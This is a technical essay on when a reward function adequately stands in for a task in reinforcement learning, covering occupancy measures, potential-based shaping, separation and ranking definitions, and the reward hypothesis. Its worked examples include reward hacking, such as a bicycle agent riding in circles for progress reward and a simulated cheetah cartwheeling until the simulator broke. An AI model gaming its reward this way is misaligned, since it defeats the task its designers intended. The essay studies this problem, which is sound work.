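# When a reward function separates successful policies from failing ones

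## Tasks, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. A reward function supplies this feedback by assigning a number to each step of the agent's behaviour, and the learning algorithm searches for behaviour that makes the total large. Designers write the reward function to stand in for a task they want done, such as delivering a parcel or driving a car safely, and rarely care about the total itself.

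The substitution can fail. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and added a reward for progress. The agent earned a lot of reward by riding in circles and repeatedly collecting the progress reward, but it did not reach the goal. Researchers have proposed several definitions of when a reward function counts as a proper substitute, and all of them use the same few terms.

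### A small decision problem

The setting is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Similarly, a Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The environment is the MDP without its reward function, and many different tasks can share the same environment.

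A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It can be deterministic, always picking the same action in a given state, or randomised, giving a probability for each action. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting makes early rewards count for more than late ones and keeps the sum finite when the trajectory never ends.

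One policy can produce many trajectories, because the environment or the policy itself can be random. The policy's utility under a reward function r, written U_r(π), is the probability-weighted average of their returns. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy driving example in which a safe trip has return 10, staying parked has return 0 and a crash has return −50. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes otherwise has expected return 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward function ranks it above staying parked, though a person would probably prefer to stay parked.

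The regret of a policy under a reward function r is the highest utility that any policy attains under r, minus the policy's own utility under r. An optimal policy has zero regret. Because regret depends on the reward function, low regret indicates good performance on the task only if r represents the task well.

For example, suppose a robot starts in a hall and should get to its charging dock. In the hall it has two actions: "go", which always takes it to the dock and earns a reward of 1, and "wait", which leaves it where it is and earns 0. The dock is a terminal state, which the robot never leaves and where it earns nothing more. With γ = 1/2, the policy "always go" has utility 1 and "always wait" has utility 0. Let U be the utility of a randomised policy that chooses between the two actions by tossing a fair coin at each step in the hall. Half the time the robot goes at once and earns 1.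 Otherwise it is still in the hall one step later, where its expected return is again U, discounted by half. So U = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × U, which gives U = 2/3 and a regret of 1/3.

### Counting visits

There is another way to reach those figures, and most of the theory of reward adequacy rests on it. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a state s and action a as

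η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where P is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves, because at every step the agent is somewhere doing something. For the robot that total is 2.

| Policy | Hall, go | Hall, wait | Dock | Utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
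| Always go | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always wait | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin at each step | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Utility is linear in the occupancy measure. The proof takes two lines, in which Σₛₐ runs over all pairs of a state and an action:

U_r(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s, a)

= Σₛₐ [Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)] r(s, a) = Σₛₐ η(s, a) r(s, a).

The return is the sum of the discounted visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that visit. If the reward also depends on the next state, r(s, a) stands for its average over the possible next states.

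A policy's utility is linear in its occupancy measure but not in its action probabilities. The fair coin goes or waits with equal probability, yet its row in the table is two thirds of the "always go" row plus one third of the "always wait" row, and its utility combines the utilities of those two policies in the same proportions. Karwowski and colleagues state that, in general, the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and that every corner belongs to a deterministic policy. A Markov reward defines a direction in that space and ranks policies by how far they lie along it. Some corner always lies furthest, so some deterministic policy is always optimal.

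It also follows that no Markov reward can separate two ways of behaving that have the same occupancy measure. Suppose the robot tosses a weighted coin once, before it starts, then either always goes (probability 2/3) or always waits (probability 1/3). This is not a policy in the sense above, since the robot has to remember the toss, but its visit counts are exactly those in the table's last row. Every Markov reward with this discount factor therefore gives it the same utility as the robot that tosses a fair coin at each step. A person might well see a difference between them, because the robot that keeps tossing is certain to reach the dock eventually, while the robot that tosses once has a one in three chance of staying in the hall for ever.

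### Defining a task and expressing it

We can call that difference important only if we have some idea of the task that does not come from the reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) separate the task from the reward with a thought experiment in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Alice, a designer, has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent, maximises whatever reward he receives. Alice must answer two questions, what her task is and which signal would convey it to Bob. Abel and colleagues treat reward as an answer to the second question. Once the task is described separately, we can ask whether a given reward function expresses it correctly. If the task were simply the reward function, the reward function could not be wrong, and the circling bicycle would not count as a failure.

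Abel and colleagues consider a four-by-three grid with a wall, a goal square and a fire square. The episode ends when Bob enters the goal or the fire. The standard description of the task is to reach the goal as quickly as possible. This identifies the best behaviour but does not rank the others, and Alice may care a good deal whether an imperfect Bob walks into the fire or idles harmlessly at the start. Abel and colleagues therefore allow richer descriptions, such as a set of acceptable policies or an ordering of policies or trajectories from better to worse.

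Abel later recast the distinction in terms from linguistics, working with the psychologist Mark Ho. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat reward as syntax, a notation whose meaning lies in the preferences over behaviour that it represents. A reward of 7 has meaning only when there is a rule for combining rewards into utilities, and those utilities rank policies.

Reward can also make learning faster. Abel and colleagues, following Sorg, describe "bread crumbs" that lead an agent to a solution. If a robot arm receives a reward only after it has reached for an object, gripped it and put it in the right place, an untrained arm may try for a very long time before it receives any reward. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. The agent then trains on the sum of the task reward and the added rewards, but the designer still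 judges it by the task reward alone.

A reward can do one of these jobs well and the other badly. A reward given only at the dock may describe the robot's task perfectly, yet the robot may learn slowly from it. Frequent rewards along the way may speed up learning but produce unintended behaviour, as they did with the bicycle. Adequacy here concerns the first job, which is to pick out the right behaviour, assuming an agent can optimise the reward.

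### Different numbers, same ranking

One kind of shaping is safe on that count. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number (a rough score for how promising the state is, say), and add the discounted change in potential to every step:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that this never changes which policies are optimal. The reason is a cancellation. Along a trajectory the agent gains the potential of each state on arrival and gives the same amount back on departure, and the discounting matches, so everything in the middle drops out. After n steps, in the form that *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives, the return has changed by

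γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the trajectory never ends and Φ is bounded, the left-hand term goes to zero. If the trajectory ends, the designer removes that term by setting Φ to zero in terminal states. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the agent's starting state. Every policy's utility therefore shifts by the same constant, and the whole ranking of policies, including which is best, stays the same. This requires that the policies being compared start in the same state or from the same distribution of states. Muslimani and colleagues proved that without this condition some choice of potential can reverse a preference.

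In the robot's case, suppose the hall has a potential of 4 and the dock a potential of 0. Going then earns 1 + 0 − 4 = −3, and waiting earns 0 + 2 − 4 = −2. The utility of each policy falls by 4, to −3 for "always go", −10/3 for the coin-tosser and −4 for "always wait". Going is therefore still best, although someone who read the rewards step by step would conclude that the designer wants the robot to wait.

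The same cancellation explains what went wrong with the bicycle. Under a potential, single steps of a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, as Bahrpeyma points out, but the discounted total is the same for every policy, so riding in circles earns nothing extra. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except positive rescaling may lead to worse policies.

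None of this guarantees that shaping helps. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect on the updates as starting the learner's value estimates at the potential Φ. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at the values, and a bad guess can slow learning. Even changes that have no effect in theory can matter in practice. Müller and Kudenko link learning speed to the choice of potential in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). According to Bahrpeyma, they found that adding a constant to the potential measurably improved shaping when the learner was a deep neural network.

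Positive rescaling preserves the ranking of policies. If every reward is multiplied by 10, every utility becomes ten times as large. Regret also grows tenfold, whereas shaping does not affect it. A statement such as "the policy's regret is below 0.1" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows the scale of the reward.

Because of these invariances, a reward function's adequacy can't be defined by how close its values are to the correct ones. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward function and a large positive multiple of it can differ by any amount and still rank all policies identically. Conversely, a reward function scaled almost to zero has nearly the same values as its own negative, but the two rank policies in opposite orders. *STARC* also cites a result that, in a given environment, two reward functions produce the same ranking if and only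 if the first can be turned into the second by potential-based shaping, positive rescaling, and redistributing reward among an action's possible next states without changing the average.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) observe that people who infer a reward function from data often don't need to recover the one true reward, because all the candidates that fit the data may lead to the same outcome in a given application. Whether a difference between rewards matters depends on what the reward is used for.

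### The question and four answers

Given an environment and a task described independently of any reward function, what must be true of a reward function for it to stand in for that task?

Under one definition, a reward function captures a task if every acceptable policy, meaning one that counts as accomplishing the task, has higher utility than every failing policy. A stricter definition requires the reward to rank all policies in the same order as the task does. Other researchers define the task by a success predicate, a yes-or-no test of whether a trajectory or policy accomplishes the task, and call a reward adequate if optimising that reward produces behaviour that passes. The task can also be a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, such as "avoid the fire until the goal is reached". The reward is then adequate if the policies with the highest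 utility are those most likely to make the formula true.

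## Separating acceptable from failing policies by a return threshold

On the return-threshold view, a task divides policies into acceptable and failing ones, and a reward function only has to give every acceptable policy a higher return than every failing one.

### Why good enough may be enough

People who use a trained agent rarely need the best possible policy. A parcel robot that nearly always arrives is usually good enough, as is a car that hardly ever crashes. In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li (2024) start from this observation in their work on imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. They argue that high performance under a suitable reward function is often adequate in real applications, even if it is not optimal. They don't assume that the expert is optimal either.

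A return threshold avoids problems with two alternative definitions. A definition based only on the optimal policy gives no information about policies that fall slightly short of it, which are what training on a large problem usually produces. A definition based on a full ranking requires judgements the designer may not have. A car that crashes on 30% of its trips is presumably better than one that crashes on 31%, but she would reject both, so she doesn't need to compare them. With a threshold, she only has to say which policies she would accept. Many tasks already have a pass mark, such as reaching a target state with a probability above 90%, an example given in *PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023).

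A threshold also leaves the designer more room for error. The reward function can still be adequate if she misjudges how much better one acceptable policy is than another, or how bad the failing policies are relative to each other. If every acceptable policy earns more than every failing one, she can use the return of the worst acceptable policy to test for success, since any policy that earns at least that much is acceptable.

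There are several ways to make this idea precise, and they differ a good deal in strength.

### A car that can park or drive

The toy driving reward from Muslimani and colleagues (10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked, −50 for a crash) is enough to tell them apart. Suppose the car can either stay parked or drive, and that each driving policy has its own probability p of arriving safely. Otherwise it crashes. The example leaves out policies that choose at random between parking and driving. The utility of a driving policy is then

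U(p) = 10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50.

Alice, the designer, accepts any policy with a crash risk of at most 1%. Driving is therefore acceptable when p is at least 0.99. Parking is also acceptable, because a parked car does not crash.

The weakest condition worth considering is that every optimal policy is acceptable to Alice. If the agent finds a policy with the highest possible utility, Alice can then accept it. The condition has to cover every optimal policy because two policies could tie for the highest utility, and the agent could learn either one.

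Suppose p can take any value from 0 to 1 on a dry road. Perfect driving is acceptable and earns 10, more than any other policy, so the reward function meets the condition. Now suppose no policy can do better than p = 0.95 on an icy road. The best driver earns 60 × 0.95 − 50 = 7, which beats parking, but it crashes on one trip in twenty. The optimal policy now fails, even though the reward function and the task haven't changed. Whether a reward function is adequate therefore depends on the task and the environment too.

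Even on the dry road, the condition doesn't guarantee Alice an acceptable driver if training stops early. A driver with p = 0.985 has a return of 9.1, a regret of only 0.9 on a scale from −50 to 10, but it still fails because it crashes on 1.5% of its trips.

### Intervals of success and failure

In their 2023 preprint, Zhou and Li define when a reward function is aligned with a task, and they intend the definition to cover policies that are good but not optimal. They describe the task by a test that classifies each policy as a success or a failure. The reward function is aligned with the task if its range of utilities contains two intervals, S and F, such that every policy with utility in S succeeds and every policy with utility in F fails. S must lie entirely above F and extend up to the highest utility any policy attains. Policies with utilities between the two intervals may succeed or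 fail.

The −50 reward on the dry road satisfies this definition with S = [9.4, 10] and F = [−50, 0). A utility of at least 9.4 requires p ≥ 0.99, and a utility below 0 means that p is below 5/6, a crash risk of more than one in six. F excludes 0 because parking, which is acceptable, and driving with p = 5/6, which fails, both earn 0. Between 0 and 9.4 there are only failing drivers.

The printed formula needs a small repair. With "sup" for the upper end of an interval and "inf" for its lower end, the preprint's first condition reads

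(S ≠ ∅) ∧ (sup S = max U) ∧ (F ≠ ∅) ⇒ inf S > sup F),

with a closing bracket that has no partner. Read literally, this is one long implication, and an implication is true whenever its left side is false. We could take both S and F to be empty. The left side would then be false, the condition would hold, and there would be no policies in either interval left to check. Every reward function would count as aligned with every task.

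The stray bracket suggests what the formula should have been:

(S ≠ ∅) ∧ (sup S = max U) ∧ (F ≠ ∅ ⇒ inf S > sup F).

On this reading, S must exist and reach the top, and F, if it exists, must lie below S. Zhou and Li's explanation in the surrounding text supports this repair. They say that under a misaligned reward function even the optimal policy cannot accomplish the task, which would make no sense if empty intervals were enough.

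### How little the intervals can say

The repaired interval definition is still weak, because it is equivalent to the condition that every optimal policy is acceptable. If a suitable S exists, it contains the highest utility, so every optimal policy is acceptable. Conversely, if every optimal policy is acceptable, S can be just the highest utility and F can be empty, since the definition sets no minimum width for S.

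Zhou and Li rely on this themselves. They prove that a reward function learned from demonstrations is misaligned exactly when its optimal policy fails, and in the proof S is the single point at that policy's utility. (The proof takes for granted that no failing policy ties with it.)

Suppose Alice tolerates no crashes at all. On the dry road, the −50 reward is aligned, with S containing only the number 10. A driver who crashes once in ten thousand trips earns 9.994 and fails. The reward counts as aligned here just as it did when S was 0.6 wide, although the practical situation is very different.

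The useful information is therefore in the widths of the intervals and the distance between them. A policy is certain to succeed if its regret is no more than the width of S. In Alice's original task, a driver's regret is 10 − (60p − 50) = 60(1 − p), or sixty times the crash risk, so a width of 0.6 corresponds to a crash risk of 1%. The gap between S and F is 9.4 here, and a utility in that gap is not enough to determine whether a policy passes. Like regret, the width and the gap grow with the scale of the rewards, so it is more informative to say that S takes up 1% of the full range of utilities.

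The preprint's guarantees for its learning method, which trains a policy to do well under many candidate reward functions at once, depend on these quantities. To guarantee success, Zhou and Li require a policy whose regret under every candidate is smaller than the width of the narrowest interval S among the aligned candidates. If one of those intervals is a single point, its width is zero, and the guarantee never applies because no policy has negative regret.

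A weaker guarantee, that the learned policy stays out of F, requires both S and F to be narrower than the distance between them. With F = [−50, 0), the dry road fails this requirement, because F is 50 wide and the distance is 9.4. But the formal conditions do not require F to start at the bottom of the range, so F = [−5, 0) is also allowed, and it meets the requirement. This does little harm, because the proof uses only the width of S. Still, it is odd for a theorem's hypothesis to depend on a choice of interval that the definition leaves open. Anyone who uses the interval definition should state the widths and the distance along with the verdict.

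### Every failing policy below every acceptable one

The version that Zhou and Li published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, drops the intervals. A task now consists of a set of policies, a non-empty subset of acceptable ones, and a partial order, meaning a ranking that may leave some pairs uncompared. Every acceptable policy must rank at least as high as every failing one. Let L_r be the lowest utility of any acceptable policy under the reward function r. Then r is aligned with the task if and only if

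U_r(π) < L_r for every failing policy π.

This is a separating reward in the strict sense, because a policy passes if its utility is at least L_r and fails otherwise.

The −50 reward does not meet this standard, even on the dry road. Parking is acceptable and earns 0, so L_r is 0, but the failing driver with p = 0.9 earns 4. An agent that has so far discovered only these two policies will prefer the failing one. The interval definition permits this because a utility of 4 lies between S and F.

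A heavier penalty for crashing solves the problem. Let a crash pay c instead of −50, so that a driver earns 10p + c(1 − p). The failing drivers are those with p below 0.99, and the most successful of them come as close to 0.99 as we like. For all of them to earn less than parking, a driver at exactly 0.99 must earn no more than 0:

9.9 + 0.01c ≤ 0, so c ≤ −990.

At c = −990, the driver's utility is 1000p − 990. A perfect driver earns 10, a driver with p = 0.99 earns 0, the same as parking, and every worse driver earns less than 0. With a heavier penalty, the driver with p = 0.99 becomes the acceptable policy with the lowest utility, and the failing drivers still earn less. The original penalty of −50 was almost twenty times too small. Under that penalty, driving breaks even with parking at a crash risk of one in six, while Alice's limit is one in a hundred.

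The critical penalty depends on which policies exist. On the icy road, parking is the only acceptable policy and the best driver has p = 0.95, so any crash value below −190 is enough. If drivers on the dry road came only in whole percentages, the best failing driver would have p = 0.98, and any value below −490 would be enough. A designer who doesn't know what the agent will be able to do can't be sure that a penalty is large enough, though −990 works in all three cases here.

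An enormous crash penalty preserves the separation but can change which acceptable policy is optimal. Suppose the best driver has p = 0.992. With a crash value of −990, this driver's expected return is 2, which beats parking. With −2000, it is about −6, so the optimal policy is to park. Both policies are acceptable, so strict separation gives no reason to prefer the lighter penalty.

### The utility gap

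The utility gap is the distance between the lowest utility of an acceptable policy and the highest utility of a failing one. Strict separation can hold even when this gap is zero. On the dry road with continuous values of p, this happens at any penalty of 990 or more, because there are failing drivers arbitrarily close to p = 0.99. The "highest" failing utility is then a limit that no failing policy reaches, so each failing driver still earns less than every acceptable policy.

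When the gap is zero, the policies are in the right order, but a small error in estimating utility from a limited number of trips can put a policy on the wrong side of the threshold. If p is limited to whole percentages and a crash is worth −990, the driver with p = 0.98 earns −10 and the lowest acceptable policies earn 0, so the gap is 10. Any policy can then be classified correctly by checking whether its estimated utility is above or below −5, as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

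A heavier crash penalty widens the gap only in proportion to the full range of utilities. At −1990, the gap doubles to 20 and the range doubles from 1000 to 2000, so the gap is still 1% of the range. Each rare crash also lowers the return by more, so estimates from the same number of trips vary more widely.

No crash penalty would work if the example also allowed random mixtures of parking and driving. Consider a car that stays parked 99 days in 100 and drives into a wall on the other day. Its crash risk is 1%, so it is acceptable by Alice's rule, and its utility is 0.01c. A car that drives every day with p just below 0.99 fails, but its utility is nearly 9.9 + 0.01c. The failing policy therefore scores almost 9.9 higher for any value of c. Only a reward function that gives the same reward for arriving as for parking, and less for crashing, separates acceptable from failing policies in this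 larger set. This is an example of the limits on what a Markov reward can express.

### Equal and range realisation

Abel and colleagues had already studied rewards for sets of acceptable policies. They consider deterministic policies in finite environments with a fixed starting state, and distinguish two ways a reward function can realise such a set.

Under equal realisation, every acceptable policy is optimal and every other policy has lower utility. Under range realisation, acceptable policies may differ in utility, as long as each is within some tolerance ε of the optimum and every failing policy has lower utility than all of them. Setting ε to zero gives equal realisation. Range realisation imposes the same inequality as strict separation, so the 2024 definition applies that inequality to a broader class of policies and adds an order. Zhou and Li say they build their notion of a task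 on this earlier framework.

Equal realisation is strictly more demanding than range realisation. Abel and colleagues prove this with an environment that has two states and two actions in each. Three of the four deterministic policies are acceptable, and the only failing policy takes the second action in both states. A reward function that gives less reward for the second action than for the first realises this set in the range sense, since the failing policy always takes the worse action. Equal realisation is impossible because, if the three acceptable policies are all optimal, switching to the second action in either state alone does not lower the return. Switching in both states therefore does not lower it either, so the failing policy is also optimal.

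The driving example has the same difficulty on the dry road. The drivers with p = 0.99 and p = 1 are both acceptable, but they can tie only if a crash gets the same reward as a safe trip. All drivers would then tie, including those who always crash, so no choice of rewards makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal.

Abel and colleagues nevertheless take equal realisation as their standard case, because it is a policy ordering with just two classes and so fits their account of such orderings. This seems the less natural choice for someone who wants a policy that is good enough. Alice accepts a crash risk of 1%, but she has no reason to object to a reward function that gives more reward for a risk of zero.

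The utility gap also appears in their method for designing rewards. Their algorithm for equal realisation uses linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. It maximises the margin by which competing policies must fall short of the acceptable ones, while requiring the acceptable policies to tie. If the largest margin is not positive, the algorithm reports that no suitable reward function exists. Scaling up the rewards also scales up the margin, so the size of the margin is informative only when the rewards are bounded.

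The table applies the four conditions to the driving example, with Alice's limit of a 1% crash risk throughout.

| Condition | Dry road, crash −50 | Icy road, crash −50 | Dry road, crash −990 | Icy road, crash −990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every optimal policy is acceptable | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interval definition | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strict separation, or range realisation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
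| Equal realisation | No | No | No | Yes |

Equal realisation implies strict separation, which in turn implies the interval definition, since that requires only that every optimal policy be acceptable. Neither converse holds in general. The last column is a special case because parking is the only acceptable policy on the icy road, so there is no other acceptable policy whose return it must equal. With a crash value of −990, the best driving policy earns −40.

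### A second, higher threshold

L_r marks the boundary between passing and failing, but it does not show whether a policy that earns far more than L_r is also far better at the task. To address this, Zhou and Li use the task's order to define a second threshold in the 2024 paper. A cut at a utility that some policy attains puts the policies at or above that utility on the upper side and the rest on the lower side. The cut respects the task's order if every policy on the upper side ranks at least as high as every policy on the lower side. The second threshold, here called H_r, is the highest utility at which a cut respects the order.

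For a separating reward, H_r is never below L_r. Exactly the acceptable policies have returns of at least L_r, and they outrank the failing ones by the definition of a task. So L_r is a valid threshold, and H_r is the highest valid threshold. A policy whose return reaches L_r meets what Zhou and Li call weak acceptance, and one whose return reaches H_r meets strong acceptance.

H_r depends on how Alice ranks the acceptable policies. On the dry road with a crash value of −990, L_r is 0 and the highest utility is 10. If she is very cautious and ranks parking above all driving, and safer drivers above less safe ones, any cut above 0 puts parking below drivers that she considers worse, so H_r is 0, the same as L_r. If she instead ranks perfect driving first, parking second and the other drivers after that in order of safety, a cut at 10 puts only perfect driving on the upper side, as she wants,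 so H_r is 10.

Zhou and Li treat a high H_r as a sign that high utility goes with high rank. In their view, a separating reward matches the task better when the interval from L_r to H_r is wide and the interval from H_r to the maximum is narrow. But H_r reaches the maximum whenever the policies that are optimal under the reward are also at the top of the task's order, even if the reward sorts the policies below them badly. Under Alice's second ranking, for example, H_r is at its maximum, yet the driver with p = 0.995 earns 5 and parking earns 0, although she ranks parking higher. Even the original −50 reward, which is not a separating reward, has an H_r of 10 under this ranking.

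The paper's guarantees about its learning method require that, among the aligned candidates, the largest distance from H_r to the maximum be smaller than the smallest distance from L_r to H_r. The −990 reward cannot meet this condition under Alice's cautious ranking, because the distance from L_r to H_r is then zero. Zhou and Li suggest that the condition is easier to meet for tasks with a binary outcome, such as reaching a goal while avoiding an obstacle.

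A lemma in the paper's appendix also needs correcting, because it states that a reward function is misaligned whenever H_r is less than or equal to L_r. The claim holds when H_r is lower but can fail when the two are equal. Alice's cautious ranking is one counterexample, and the ordinary reinforcement learning task is another. Zhou and Li describe that task as the case where only the optimal policies under a given reward function are acceptable. That reward function separates the acceptable policies from the rest by construction, yet both thresholds equal the highest utility.

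### Moving the pass mark

So far Alice has accepted a car that never goes anywhere. Suppose she now requires the car to arrive safely on at least 99% of its trips, so parking counts as a failure. On the dry road, the original −50 reward is then a separating reward, because the acceptable drivers earn at least 9.4 while parking and all the other drivers earn less. The same reward function was inadequate when she required only that the car crash rarely.

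The driver with p = 0.9 still earns more than parking. Both policies now fail, so strict separation places no condition on their order, which does no harm as long as the agent reaches an acceptable policy. On the icy road, no policy arrives on 99% of its trips, so the set of acceptable policies is empty and the 2024 definition does not apply. An agent that maximises the −50 reward will still drive, with a crash risk of 5%, when it could have stayed parked. If Alice cares which failing policy she ends up with, she has to rank those policies as well.

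## Matching a full ranking of policies

On the icy road, Alice would much rather have a car that stays parked than one that crashes on one trip in twenty, but a return threshold counts both as failures. Under a stricter standard, a reward function is adequate only if it ranks all policies, including failing ones, as the designer would.

### Why the failing policies matter

A learning algorithm works through a series of candidate policies, mostly with rising returns, and stops when time runs out or the returns level off. The early candidates are usually poor, and the last one may still fail. If the agent learns in the real world, each candidate has real effects while the agent is using it.

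*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes no assumptions about which policies the search will visit. Algorithms often settle on policies that are not optimal, and better optimisation can suddenly produce unexpected behaviour. The paper cites an experiment on Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated running task, in which the agent learned to cartwheel and outscored earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator. A designer who can't predict where the search will stop has good reason to want every increase in return to be a real improvement.

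*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) also suggests that the preferences we would want a general-purpose agent to serve may be so complex that no agent ever acts on them optimally. The agent would then only ever choose among suboptimal policies, so the ranking of those policies is what matters.

### Orders on policies and on trajectories

Abel and colleagues define a policy order as a partial order on the deterministic policies of an environment. For any two policies, Alice can rank one above the other, call them equal, or leave them uncompared. A reward function r realises the order if U_r(π₁) is greater than U_r(π₂) whenever she ranks π₁ above π₂, and the two utilities are equal whenever she calls the policies equal. The utilities of the remaining pairs can fall in any order.

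Strict separation also fits this definition. It corresponds to an order that places every acceptable policy above every failing one and leaves all other pairs unranked. Alice can then add comparisons one at a time, up to a complete ranking.

One more judgement is enough to deal with the icy road. Suppose drivers come only in whole percentages, and Alice ranks parking below every driver who arrives on at least 99% of trips but above every other driver. With 10 for a safe trip, 0 for parking and c for a crash, the reward function has to satisfy

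9.9 + 0.01c > 0 and 9.8 + 0.02c < 0,

so c must lie between −990 and −490. At −600, the agent learns to drive perfectly on the dry road. On the icy road the best driver earns 9.5 − 30 = −20.5, so the agent stays parked, as Alice would wish.

Abel and colleagues also define trajectory orders, which compare trajectories of a fixed length by their discounted returns. These can describe both which goal the agent should reach and how it should get there. For example, Alice might want the agent to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point within twenty.

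When outcomes depend partly on chance, though, an order on trajectories does not determine the order on policies. Alice ranks a safe trip above staying parked and staying parked above a crash. Every negative value of c gives this order, but a driver who crashes on one trip in ten earns more reward on average than a parked car when c is −50 and less when c is −990. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, explain that an order on outcomes does not specify how much better one outcome is than another. The usual remedy is to ask for preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes.

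### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) specifies exactly which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

A goal can be described as a set of preferences between lotteries over finite histories (sequences of observations and actions). These preferences don't refer to any particular environment. One policy is at least as good as another if, beyond some length, its histories are always at least as good as the other's. Abel and Ho call this a natural choice but not the only one, since it lets the preference switch back and forth for a long time before it settles.

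On this reading, a Markov reward represents the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on expected utility in the 1940s.

Completeness requires Alice to compare every pair of lotteries, though she may find them equally good. Transitivity rules out circular preferences: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she must like A at least as much as C. Independence requires that a part shared by two lotteries not affect which one she prefers. If she prefers an apple to a banana, she must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.

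Continuity requires that if Alice ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This break-even point lets us work out the size of a reward from her preferences between lotteries. In the driving example, we can ask her what crash risk would make driving exactly as good as staying parked. If she answers 1%, and we set a safe trip at 10 and parking at 0, a crash must be worth −990, as in the earlier calculation.

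Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if the expected value of some utility function u ranks all lotteries correctly. This is enough for the reward hypothesis if the reward may depend on the whole history, because the designer can set the reward at each step to the change in u that the step brings about. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference.

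Let t be a single step, consisting of an observation and an action, and let t·A be that step followed by the lottery A. Written with utilities, the axiom is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on the step. Putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by γ(t). When γ(t) is 1, a person who faces a fair coin toss between two futures does not mind which of them the extra step delays.

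The familiar form of the return follows almost at once. Let B be the empty history, with utility zero, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

which is the reward now plus the discounted utility of what follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that this r is unique apart from positive rescaling. Potential-based shaping is no longer harmless here, because the preferences also compare finite histories that end in different places, and the shaping term for the final state does not cancel.

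### Preferences that break the axioms

Suppose a patrol robot checks one of two gates each hour for two hours, and Alice wants it to check both. After it has checked the north gate, she prefers that it check the south gate, and after the south gate she prefers the north. The fifth axiom then requires a visit to the south gate to have both a higher and a lower utility than a visit to the north gate. No Markov reward can represent this sensible preference unless the robot's observations record which gate it has already checked. Bowling and colleagues find the same conflict in a task in which the agent must choose different actions in two states.

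Reasonable people can reject some of the other axioms too. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to completeness because some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable. A reward function implies a comparison even where Alice has made no judgement, and two reward functions that agree with everything she has said may imply different comparisons there.

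A limit on risk can violate independence. Suppose Alice rejects any policy with a crash risk above 1% and, among the rest, prefers the one with the most arrivals. She therefore prefers a parked car to a driver who crashes on 1.5% of trips. Now suppose each policy applies only on alternate days, with the car parked on the others. The driver's overall crash risk falls to 0.75%, which is within the limit, and the driver still arrives more often than a car that is always parked, so her preference reverses. The same conflict ruled out every crash penalty in the earlier example once the car could mix parking and driving. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward while keeping another above a limit can also violate continuity.

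Continuity also fails if Alice won't accept any risk of crashing, however small, in order to arrive, because then no mixture of arriving and crashing is exactly as good as parking. According to Bowling and colleagues, Hausner dropped this axiom in 1953 and got utilities with several dimensions. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for decision processes with lexicographic priorities, in which a lower priority matters only when the higher ones are tied.

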